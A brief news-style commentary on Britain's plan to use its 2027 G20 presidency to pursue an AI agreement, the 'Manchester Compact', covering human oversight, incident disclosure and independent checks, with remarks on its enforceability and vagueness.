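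Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact would not begin as an alliance against either. Britain has no obvious way to enforce it, and a text that both countries could sign may be vague. Disclosure is the part most likely to help in a crisis, if governments must report incidents within hours.
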